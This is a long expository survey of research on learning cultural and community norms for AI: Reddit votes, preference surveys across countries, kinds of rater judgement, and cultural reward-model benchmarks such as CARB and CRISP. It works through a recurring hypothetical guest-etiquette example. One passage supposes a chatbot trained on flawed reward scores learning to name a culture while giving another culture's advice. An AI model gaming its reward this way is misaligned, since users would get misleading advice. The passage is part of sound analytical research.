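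*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 45 subreddits and 19 attributes. Nine attributes concern style, such as sarcasm and directness, and ten are broad values, such as tradition and security. A large language model wrote versions of comments that differed in one attribute, and small models learned to detect that attribute from pairs of these versions. A preference model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in each context. The table shows how often different models picked the comment with the higher net vote.

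| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on later comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no training on the votes | 57.9% | Not reported |
| Trained on posts, comments and votes | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| The same, with the time of posting (Park and colleagues) | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| The same, with attributes (Li and colleagues) | 84.9% | 69.3% |

GPT-4o did little better than chance, although its training text presumably included a great deal from Reddit. Newer models may do better, but the comparison suggests that local votes contain information that general knowledge doesn't supply.

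Adding the attributes improved accuracy by only about one point, so they are mainly useful for describing communities. The model gave most weight to length in r/AskHistorians, which expects thorough answers, and to sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following bad instructions exactly. These profiles are plausible but explain little of the voting. In r/AskHistorians, the correlation between length and preference was 0.12.

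The last column is a mild version of the new-case test. The models had learned from comments made in 2022, and when Li and colleagues tested them on comments from January 2023, even the best lost more than 15 points. Topics and users change from month to month, but the norms of the 45 communities probably hadn't changed much. Much of what the models had learned must therefore have been something other than lasting norms.

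### What votes and removals reveal, and what distorts them

A vote has some advantages over a paid comparison. It comes from a known community, so a developer doesn't have to guess whose standard it reflects. The voter also has no instructions to follow and no employer to please. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a paid rater who, when asked to recommend television, chooses a nature documentary over a reality show because it looks more respectable. The texts being judged are also written by people, so they show a wider range of bad behavior than a well-trained chatbot's responses do.

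Removals are even more useful for learning norms, because a removal is a sanction. A moderator who deletes a joke has treated it as a breach, whereas a reader who ignores it may only have found it dull. Comparing what moderators delete with what readers vote down could help with the separation test. An unpopular joke that stays up probably broke no norm, like the guest who asks for coffee and unlike the one who accepts at once.

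Popularity distorts votes because people can only vote on what they see. The models in the table were more accurate when given each comment's posting time, which suggests that votes partly measure exposure. Spangher and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged the same cultural works differently depending on what they knew of others' choices. Upvotes are also ambiguous, like answers to "which response is better?", because they can mean that a comment was proper, useful or funny.

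Moderation also affects the record. A few moderators apply posted rules, so their removals may reflect those rules more than what members would correct unprompted. Moderators also remove the worst breaches from view. Park and colleagues, who left deleted comments out of their data, found that every community they studied relied more on reward than on punishment, but this may be partly because moderators had already deleted the comments members would have punished.

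Self-selection is harder to correct. In 2021, users who disliked the tone of r/wallstreetbets left to start r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new forum became more supportive and less jokey over time, while the old one moved in the opposite direction. People who object to a norm can easily leave an online forum, and the votes of those who stay then make the norm look more widely accepted than it was.

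## Preference surveys across countries: who is asked, what they see and what they are asked

Reddit users choose which forum to join and can leave if they dislike its norms. In a survey, researchers choose the participants, the answers they see and the question they are asked. All three choices affect whether the results can reveal a community's norms.

Recruiting raters from many countries does not ensure that their choices reflect the norms of those countries. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues point out in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024) that close to half of the raters for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi. But Coyne notes that OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. A Bangladeshi rater who passed that test had shown she could judge as the researchers did, so her choices are poor evidence of norms in Bangladesh.

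Hannah Kirk and colleagues created PRISM (2024), a dataset meant to record how people differ. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots, mostly about topics on which values vary, and made 27,172 comparisons between answers. They wrote their own prompts, and the first answers they saw came from 21 language models. PRISM stores each person's choices separately, so a developer can look for groups among the participants. However, only 1 percent of the comparisons are in a language other than English, and the part with a balanced mix of ages, genders and ethnicities covers only the United States and the United Kingdom. Only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so researchers can't compare two people's judgments of the same answers.

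### A survey of 15,000 people

The answers people choose between may also be too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by comparing what people in five countries prefer with what language models usually write.

They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. For example, when someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might mention the support of their faith, and a secular one might say that healing takes time. The second dimension runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression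 values, which stress autonomy and tolerance.

The survey used 60 everyday prompts, including requests for travel tips, a wedding toast and help talking to one's mother. Each came with four short answers written by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. One was the model's default answer, two expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, and one was balanced. Seventy percent of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each participant chose a favourite answer for each of 20 prompts. Professionals translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

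The researchers scored each person on a dimension by averaging their choices, counting a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. In all five countries, the scores clustered around the middle, with many people on either side. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o compare each model's answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

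### What the 41 percent figure measures

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59 percent of people were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models.

The main analysis leaves out cases in which participants chose a model's default answer, so the 41 percent figure doesn't measure how often people liked the models' answers. American participants chose Llama's default answer in 61 percent of cases, and Indian participants did so in 35 percent. There is a good reason to exclude these choices: the default answer usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression one, which gave people two chances to pick that side. But the exclusion also removes the cases in which people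 were happiest with what a model would normally write. When the researchers put these choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country still favoured survival values.

Each person's score also depends on very few choices. An American who saw 20 prompts would have seen about 14 on the two main dimensions. After the default choices were removed, only five or six would have remained, or about three per dimension. Someone with no leaning who picked at random among the other three answers would, after three picks, have a 37 percent chance of scoring above the midpoint and the same chance of scoring below it. A country of such people would also have a wide spread of scores around the middle.

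The models' scores, by contrast, averaged their answers to all the relevant prompts, which evens out chance variation. This difference in averaging probably explains part of why people's scores varied more than the models' did. Asking participants the same questions again would show how much of their variation lasts. But chance can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way, which is the result that matters most for collecting comparisons. The newest Claude model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so current models may lean differently.

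The two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries for everyday prompts. Inglehart and Welzel had found large differences between countries using questions about God, national pride and whether homosexuality is justifiable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that requests for blog headlines and travel tips are too far from politics to reveal these differences. Whatever the reason, a developer would have learned little about culture from labelling these choices by country.

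National samples are also too small to show the norms of small communities. If the Valley makes up 1 percent of its country, a sample of 3,000 people includes about 30 from the Valley. Since each participant saw a third of the prompts, about ten Valley residents would have judged each one.

### Differences that the candidates hide

A model usually generates the candidate responses to a prompt independently, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks each word. Zhang and colleagues generated four responses at a time this way and measured how often at least one of them expressed a given value, which they call coverage. Across the models, coverage averaged 15 percent for traditional values and 30 percent for survival values.

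If each answer has a probability $p$ of being traditional, the chance of at least one traditional answer among four is

$$1-(1-p)^4$$

If all prompts were alike, coverage of 15 percent would mean that about 4 percent of answers were traditional. Raising coverage to 60 percent by drawing more answers would then take 23 answers per prompt, far more than a rater can sensibly compare. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help either, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

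The researchers therefore asked a model to write all four answers together, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised average coverage to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so by default.

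In the guest example, suppose a model advises accepting at once in 96 percent of its answers and refusing once in 4 percent. Four independent answers will all advise accepting at once about 85 percent of the time. In those cases, Valley raters would choose between four versions of advice they consider rude, and the reward model would learn which wording they dislike least. Recruiting more Valley raters would not help with those prompts.

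### Training on more varied candidates

To test how much this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer two Llama models towards each of the four values. They prepared three sets of candidate answers to the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o, in place of human raters, picked the candidate that best expressed the target value.

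They tested four ways of learning from these choices. The simplest method put ten chosen answers into the model's prompt as examples. The others were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, DPO, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. The same judge then compared the steered model's answers with the original model's. For the larger Llama model trained with DPO, the table shows how often the judge rated the steered model as expressing the target value better. 50 percent means training made no difference.

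| Target value | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Varied candidate answers helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. If all four candidates are equally secular, a model learns very little from the choice of the most secular one. Drawing answers from 21 models added little variety because the models were so similar.

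Negatively correlated candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller model with survival-oriented examples in its prompt, which did better with PRISM's original answers. The paper's claim that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from independent candidates is a little too strong, since one of those runs reached 68 percent, though most were close to 50 percent.

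The GRPO results are harder to compare. Some models collapsed during training, and one group answered "no" to almost everything, so the researchers strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model where necessary. The penalty was often stronger for the independent candidates, which alone could have lowered those models' results. But when the smaller model learned traditional values from one model's answers, the penalty was the same for both kinds of candidates, and the result still rose from 51 to 83 percent.

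The experiments used a judge instead of people. The judge applied one value throughout, whereas a person might choose one answer for its values, another for its length and a third for its humour. On 120 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge was right 86 percent of the time for the first dimension and 78 percent for the second. The experiments are good evidence that comparisons need varied candidates, but without human judges they can't show that human comparisons of varied candidates are enough to recover a value.

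### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used negatively correlated candidates to collect people's choices in a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, with two thirds in languages other than English. Raters responded to prepared prompts and to their own, in conversations of two to four turns. In the first turn, they chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer. Half of the raters completed at least 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Developers therefore have much more data on each person for estimating how consistent that person is and for looking for groups among the raters.

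At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can measure how much they disagree. For 44 percent of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice. One preferred an answer about a child's development because it recognised that each child develops at their own pace. An explanation like this can show whether a rater is appealing to a standard or simply likes the tone, which the choice alone cannot.

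Neither the survey nor the dataset measures a situated norm like the Valley's. The Valley and the Coast might have identical scores on both value dimensions and still disagree about second helpings. Advice to respect the host's customs expresses traditional values, but a guest who follows it still wouldn't know whether to accept a second helping. Asking a model for "diverse values" could produce four answers of this kind without producing the three that matter, A, B and C.

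Asking for diverse customs would come closer, but a model can offer only customs it has learned about. If nobody has written down the Valley's rule, the correct advice may never appear among the candidates. Members of the community could write some of the candidates themselves. In a preliminary study by Zhang and colleagues, about 200 people in each country could write their own answer when none of the prepared ones suited them, and they voted on one another's answers. Even so, residents would probably leave out exceptions nobody asked them about, as the aunt did.

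The instructions for Community Alignment also make norms harder to find. Raters had to follow their own opinion: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." This suits a study of personal preferences, but it means raters leave out their beliefs about what other people expect, which Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires.

### Three roles for a rater

Coyne's three roles for raters (extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and holding authority) differ in how far the raters' verdicts bind the developer. When raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. When raters supply evidence, the designers may not ignore it just because they would have judged differently. When raters have authority, their verdict gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if it tracks no independent truth.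 Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. He argues that its members need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer probably has to agree to be bound by them.

The roles call for different ways of collecting and using comparisons. Coyne treats evidence about facts separately from evidence about a community's views.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Suitable wording | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
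|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers and with one another | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Look for agreement between raters | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Don't require agreement with the designers or between raters | Keep the share who gave each answer |
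| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to say this?" | Don't require agreement with the designers or between raters | Choose a fair rule, perhaps starting from majority vote |

Coyne warns developers against mixing these up. If engineers from the Coast wanted evidence about the Valley but dismissed raters who disagreed with them, they would lose the people who knew the Valley's norm. He calls this self-defeat. When instructions are unclear, some raters follow company policy, others their own conscience and others what they take to be the general view, so the data mix different kinds of judgement. OpenAI's instruction to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" did not specify which to follow, and Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree. A company might also say publicly that its raters represent the population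 while selecting them for agreement with its staff. Some of the responsibility for the model's behaviour would then seem to pass to people who had little control over it.

He recommends a separate process for each kind of judgment. A developer could reasonably choose the chatbot's general style itself, but whether a remark is offensive or a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community believes, so the developer should treat raters' answers as evidence of that community's views. The Valley's manners clearly belong to this second kind. Giving raters authority would let them decide what the chatbot says, which may differ from the existing norm. A representative assembly of Valley adults might vote for a chatbot that tells guests to accept at once, and the vote might start to change the norm, but hosts could still frown at the next guest who accepted at once.

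Coyne's advice against checking agreement between raters needs a qualification for norms. People are expected to disagree about what they personally like, but if Valley members disagree widely about what their neighbours would disapprove of, this suggests that the norm is weak, that the Valley contains several communities or that the question was unclear. Developers should therefore measure how much raters disagree, without dismissing raters for disagreeing.

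### Preferring and expecting

Suppose a developer returns to the 100 adults of the divided Valley, most of whom privately dislike the ritual refusal. The developer asks them about second helpings and the drink after dinner, wording the question in three ways.

| Question on the form | Second helping | Drink after dinner |
|---|---|---|
| "Which do you prefer?" | 80 accept at once, 20 refuse once | 10 coffee, 90 tea |
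| "What would people here expect a guest to do?" | 5 accept at once, 95 refuse once | 5 coffee, 95 tea |
| "Would people here think worse of a guest who accepts at once?" or "who asks for coffee?" | 90 yes, 10 no | 3 yes, 97 no |

For second helpings, the first two rows again favour opposite answers. But the second row also gives refusing once and drinking tea the same lead, 2.94 points, so a reward model fitted to it can't separate the norm from the habit. "Expect" can mean "predict" or "require", which are two kinds of expectation in Bicchieri's definition. The third question separates them by asking directly about disapproval.

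A developer who wants to know both the norm and people's opinion of it needs to ask more than one of these questions. In at least one study comparing released models with people, researchers asked for both personal choices and perceived norms. The second and third questions also rely on raters who know the community. Someone who moved from the Coast last month can report her own preference but may be guessing about her neighbours. The word "here" also needs a definition, because a participant in a national survey might take it to mean her village, her region or the whole country.

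### Judging by the standards of a role

Many raters may already be judging by a standard, even when researchers call their answers preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that comparisons in RLHF usually record judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind", or how good something is as an example of its type. A rater who follows OpenAI's instructions judges whether an answer is a good one for an assistant to give, not whether she would enjoy reading it. On this view, her preference derives from standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model learns an approximation of those standards. They conclude that developers should align an AI system with the standards appropriate to its role, and use preferences only as evidence of them.

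The argument is encouraging for norm learning because it implies that comparisons can contain information about what people think is correct. But it is based on the questions developers ask, not on observations of raters at work. Coyne examined similar instructions and concluded that raters may not know which standard to apply. The argument also doesn't hold for every dataset, since the instructions for Community Alignment required raters to report their own preferences.

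The standard for how an assistant should answer also differs from the standard for how a guest should behave. Suppose raters see a fourth answer to the guest's question, in which the chatbot asks where the dinner is taking place. Raters from both the Valley and the Coast may choose it, because a good assistant doesn't guess when the right advice depends on local custom. A reward model trained on their choices would learn something useful about how assistants should behave. But comparisons that this answer always won would not show what the chatbot should recommend once the guest replied that she was in the Valley.

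Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that a person's answer to a survey question can differ from what is good for her and from what she thinks is right overall. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories, but still think on reflection that it shouldn't. The right way to combine answers therefore depends on what they are evidence of. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, giving everyone equal weight will produce a model that insults people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom the harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it. In the second-helpings example, that would mean asking hosts as well as guests, since the hosts would feel slighted.

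Better survey design can solve much of this. Designers can name the role and the community on the form, and ask about helpfulness, truth and manners separately. But this doesn't settle which standard the chatbot should follow when people disagree about that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system, rather than a developer adding up their preferences by an implicit rule such as the Borda count. If the Valley's traditionalists and reformers did this, they might agree that the chatbot should tell guests about the custom and let them decide. Comparisons could then help check whether the chatbot described the custom correctly.

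### Raters far from the situation

A rater usually reads about a situation she is not in. Arzberger and colleagues argue that values take on definite meaning only in particular situations, drawing on feminist epistemology, which studies how social position affects what people know. People may interpret the same value differently, serve it by different means or rank it differently against other values. They define a situation as the combination of a user with her experiences and mood, the AI system, and outside factors such as culture and friends. Much of this is missing when a rater compares two answers on a screen.

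In their example, a rater asks a chatbot for advice about stress and sees two answers, one with practical tips and one that offers sympathy. She is under acute stress herself and chooses sympathy. The developer records only her choice, so training makes the chatbot more sympathetic to everybody, including people who wanted the tips. This is a case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, but Arzberger and colleagues add that the rater may not be able to explain it, because she may not realise how much her mood affected her choice. Marking the better answer on a form does not help her find out.

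The paper proposes "situated annotation", in which developers collect each rater's verdict, circumstances and reasons, and later ask real users for the same information. It also suggests borrowing methods from design and psychology for drawing out tacit knowledge, such as games that reward players for supplying common-sense facts. Developers would check quality by comparing raters in similar situations, since there may be no single correct answer. The paper presents these ideas as directions for research and doesn't test them. It also describes a situation as having a nearly infinite number of factors, more than any form could record, but accepts that many situations have a lot in common.

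To recover a norm, a developer needs only the facts that members of the community would treat as relevant, such as whether a Valley guest is ill. A survey can describe the same dinner repeatedly, changing one fact at a time. Five such facts, each either true or false, give 32 versions of the dinner. If 100 Valley raters each judged eight versions, each version would get 25 judgments on average. These judgments would reveal exceptions that people forget to mention when asked for the rule, and supply the situations whose absence makes the new-case test so hard to pass.

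The developer still has to know which facts to vary. Raters who read a description also have to imagine how they would react, and they may overestimate their own tolerance. Videos or recordings of conversations would supply the tone and timing that written answers lack, but they cost more to make and would add other details that might sway the rater.

Users who give feedback on real situations don't have to imagine them. A guest could tell the chatbot the next day how the dinner had gone. But if the only question on the feedback form was whether the advice was helpful, a hungry guest who had accepted food at once and enjoyed it might say yes, even though the host thought her greedy. The form would need a question about how the host reacted. Even then, a host in the Valley might hide her disapproval until the guest had left, and the guest would report that all had gone well.

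## Reward models tested and trained on cultural norms

Checking whether a reward model's scores follow a community's norms requires an answer key, and the Valley, like most communities, has never published one. Four research teams have built answer keys for cultural norms and values, and each team also used its verdicts to train language models. How much can be learned from their results about recovering norms depends mainly on who decided which answers were right.

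### Who decided which answers were right

The Cultural Awareness Reward Modeling Benchmark (CARB) contains 8,576 test items, each with a prompt, one right answer and several wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Community Alignment, built it to cover ten cultures, which they identify by language, so Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture all count as Arabic. The items cover four domains: everyday knowledge about a culture, values, safety (responses to toxic prompts) and language, such as idioms.

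To get the right answers, the team gave a strong language model the prompt and a reference text about the culture, and had it write another answer if the first differed too much from the reference. For the wrong answers, the team gave 24 language models deliberately mismatched references. Human annotators checked 200 items per culture and agreed more than 80 percent of the time. In the guest example, a model given a text about the Valley's manners would write the right answer, and a model given one about the Coast's might write a wrong answer. That would be a reasonable test of whether a reward model can tell the two places apart, but it requires a text about the Valley's manners.

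Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, also started from written norms, collecting 1,636 from three existing sources. One source contains explicit norms. The other two contain quiz questions about cultures, and a language model extracted a norm from each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then devised up to three settings for each norm, with different times, places and relationships, and wrote a scenario and a question for each setting without mentioning the norm. The final dataset has 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures.

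Ten language models answered each scenario, and the team generated further answers of varying quality. Given the written norm, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how appropriate the recommended action was. Two answers to the same scenario could form a comparison if their scores differed. Yuan and colleagues fitted two Bradley-Terry reward models to these comparisons, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The reward models receive the culture, scenario, question and answer, but not the norm.

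Two people also scored 100 answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, the two people could see the written norm, so this agreement is evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can apply a given norm. It doesn't show that the norm describes the community correctly.

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a country's most common answer to a question in the World Values Survey. The researchers chose 62 questions on which the most common answer differed between countries and turned each country's answer into a statement. For Iraq, one statement is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. GPT-4o-mini acted as the reward model. It read each response alongside the relevant statements for the country and scored it 1 if it supported at least one of them, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 otherwise.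 Its labels matched the researchers' own on 81 percent of 101 responses, all judged against the statements for China.

Only *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on people from the cultures concerned. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers rated 31,700 responses, most written by language models, to 3,490 questions. They rated how culturally appropriate each response was on a ten-point scale, whereas the raters for Community Alignment had to follow their own opinion, so CARE's ratings are closer to evidence about a community. Nine more people rated a sample of the responses, and agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

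However, two students can hardly represent the whole Arab world. Guo and colleagues also left out controversial topics because people disagree about them, and this omission probably explains some of the agreement.

### How often reward models pick the right answer

In CARB, a reward model has to pick the right answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. Qwen3-235B, a general language model acting as a judge, had the highest average of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, at 76.5 percent. It scored highest in German, at 83.4 percent, and lowest in Arabic, at 69.9 percent.

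Generative reward models, which write out their assessments, took seven of the top ten places. The best classifier-based model, of the kind described at the start, averaged 73.0 percent. In English the order was reversed, with one classifier scoring 77.5 percent and Qwen3-235B scoring 71.5.

All the leading models did well on safety. Values were the hardest domain, and results there varied most across cultures. The value questions came from the World Values Survey, and people in most countries disagree about religion and the family, so some of the difficulty may come from the answers that were scored as correct.

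Yuan and colleagues tested their reward models by best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They used two sets of scenarios. NormCompass has 222 scenarios they had kept out of training, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the chosen answers from 1 to 5. CultureForest is an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, in which a separate verifier checks each answer against three norms. The table gives the results with 16 answers per scenario, averaged over six answering models.

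| How the answer was chosen | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.60 | 56.93 |
| CRISP, small | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.89 |
| CRISP, large | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.23 |
| Skywork, general | 4 billion | 3.71 | 55.37 |
| INF-ORM, general | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.44 |

INF-ORM was the best general reward model on NormCompass. Without any training on these scenarios, it achieved about 70 percent of the large CRISP model's improvement over random choice. Much of a good score on NormCompass must therefore come from general good sense, or from cultural knowledge that large models already have.

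The CRISP models also had an advantage there, because GPT-5.6 Sol both supplied their training scores and graded the test. CultureForest is better evidence for them because it uses a different judge. All seven general reward models did worse than random choice on it, while both CRISP models did better.

### Scores that follow surface features

A reward model can pick the right answer for the wrong reason. To find out what the scores respond to, Zhang and colleagues took 100 CARB items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and edited the answers in four ways. Suppose an answer tells a guest, "As people do in the Valley, refuse the first offer and accept the second." The edits would be:

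- Change the cultural content but keep the label, so that the answer still mentions the Valley but recommends accepting at once.
- Remove the label, so that the answer no longer mentions the Valley.
- Translate the answer into another language.
- Rephrase it without changing the meaning.

A good reward model should change its score a lot after the first edit and very little after the other three. Three of the ten reward models tested behaved this way, and they were among the highest-scoring on CARB. The scores of the other seven depended more on the label, language or phrasing than on the content. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to mention the Valley in every answer while giving the Coast's advice.

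Some sensitivity to language is reasonable, since a person who writes in Arabic usually wants a reply in Arabic. Zhang and colleagues also measured the five generative models indirectly, using the probability that the model would itself produce the answer rather than its verdict on the answer. That probability can change with wording for many reasons, though they report that it correlates with the verdicts.

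In another test, they translated each answer into ten languages and checked whether its score stayed the same. The stronger reward models were more consistent, but all of them favoured some languages over others, and two leaned towards English.

Politeness is harder to separate from cultural content because norms often require it. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write three answers of similar style and length to each of 100 scenarios. One followed the norm, one was sensible but omitted the decisive action, and one recommended the opposite. They kept the 71 sets of answers that the same model then ranked in that order.

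General reward models were good at ranking the appropriate answer above the vague one, but much less reliable at ranking it above its opposite. In one scenario, colleagues in Germany give a woman a farewell present. The norm is to open it in front of them. The opposite answer advised her to thank everyone warmly and open it later in private. The general models in the example scored this answer above the appropriate one, while CRISP scored the appropriate one higher.

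A person from a country where guests put presents aside unopened would probably make the same mistake as the general models. Only someone who knows the German norm would object to the advice, because it isn't rude in itself. CRISP's advantage here is good evidence that it learned something more specific than a general preference for polite answers, although the same language model wrote the answers, filtered them and supplied CRISP's training scores.

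### Writing criteria before a verdict

To make reward models less dependent on surface features, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called Think-as-Locals. A generative reward model first writes down criteria for judging the two answers in their cultural context, then gives its verdict. Reinforcement learning trains it with two rewards. It gains 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. The other reward measures how much the criteria helped. When the verdict is a single word, it is

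$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \log p(j \mid q, y_1, y_2, z) - \log p(j \mid q, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $z$ is the text containing the criteria, $j$ is the correct verdict, and $p$ is the probability the model gives that verdict. If the criteria raise this probability from 55 to 80 percent, the reward is 0.37.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB.

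| Reward model | Before training | With Think-as-Locals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4% | 84.3% |

Even the smallest of these models beat Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.0 percent on the same three languages. But most of that accuracy probably comes from the training data. When the team retrained RM-R1, an earlier reasoning reward model of the same size as the smallest one, on their data, its accuracy rose from 54.6 to 75.5 percent. Think-as-Locals added about three points. Its more distinctive benefit appeared when Zhang and colleagues repeated the editing test. With written criteria, surface features had much less effect on the scores, and cultural content became the main influence.

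Neither reward depends on whether the criteria are true of the culture. A model could write that Valley guests refuse once because the first offer is for the ancestors, and training would reinforce this explanation if it made the correct verdict more likely. The criteria might therefore help predict verdicts but be a poor guide to new cases, much like the purposes that one of Wynn and colleagues' modules made up for stars and lightning bolts.

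### Training a chatbot on the scores

Reward models are used to train chatbots as well as to pick good answers from a list. To see whether CARB predicts how well a reward model trains a chatbot, Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama model with 17 different reward models and tested each resulting model on three sets of cultural questions. The reward models' accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in scores, compared with less than 10 percent for their accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated test of general abilities. Developers can therefore use CARB to choose between reward models without training a chatbot on each. The questions mostly test knowledge about cultures, though, so CARB may be worse at predicting a chatbot's conduct.

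Yuan and colleagues trained three language models using group relative policy optimisation. They compared CRISP with the general-purpose Skywork reward model of the same size. A third version added "norm grounding supervision", an extra reward from a classifier that estimates whether the model's answer and explanation are based on the written norm.

| Policy and test | Before training | Skywork | CRISP | CRISP with norm grounding |
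|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, NormCompass | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, CultureForest | 56.18 | 23.96 | 57.60 | 60.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, NormCompass | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, CultureForest | 60.07 | 29.39 | 60.08 | 58.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, NormCompass | 2.29 | 2.77 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, CultureForest | 39.93 | 31.92 | 51.79 | 53.72 |

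Training on the Skywork reward model's scores made both Qwen models collapse on CultureForest, with performance falling gradually over 880 steps. Their results are almost as low when only valid answers count, so badly formatted output doesn't explain the drop. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 answers had lowered performance by less than two points. A small error that does little harm when a reward model picks among ordinary answers can therefore do great harm when a policy is trained to maximize that model's scores.

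It isn't clear whether the trained models' answers broke norms or became so general that the verifier found nothing in them that satisfied a norm. Under the Skywork reward, Qwen3-4B improved on NormCompass while its CultureForest score fell by more than half, so at least one of the tests probably measures something besides cultural propriety.

Giving the scoring model a written norm did not prevent the collapse either. In another comparison, a small Llama model scored answers for culture, social fit and politeness, and it was given the written norm for the culture score. Policies trained on those scores fell to between 21 and 26 on CultureForest.

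Adding norm grounding improved five of the six results for CRISP, and badly formatted answers explain the exception. Yuan and colleagues also found that training on CRISP alone helped most in scenarios where the original policy had missed the norm, and made answers worse where the policy had clearly identified it. They suggest that norm grounding protects against this loss. But they sorted the scenarios using a single answer from the original policy. Unusually good or bad answers tend to be followed by more typical ones, so some of the same pattern would appear even if training had no effect.

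Guo and colleagues used DPO to train models directly on native speakers' ratings, pairing the highest-rated response to each question with the lowest-rated one. GPT-4o then scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 against human-written references. The table shows the scores for questions on social norms before and after training.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 7.55 → 7.90 | 6.33 → 6.93 | 5.67 → 5.80 |
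| Llama3.1-8B | 4.62 → 5.36 | 2.87 → 3.70 | 2.47 → 2.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.48 → 7.66 | 5.44 → 5.55 | 4.13 → 4.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.93 → 4.53 | 2.03 → 2.46 | 2.40 → 2.43 |

All twelve scores rose, by about 0.4 points on average. Each score is based on only 30 questions, so the smallest gains could easily be due to chance, but the overall direction is convincing.

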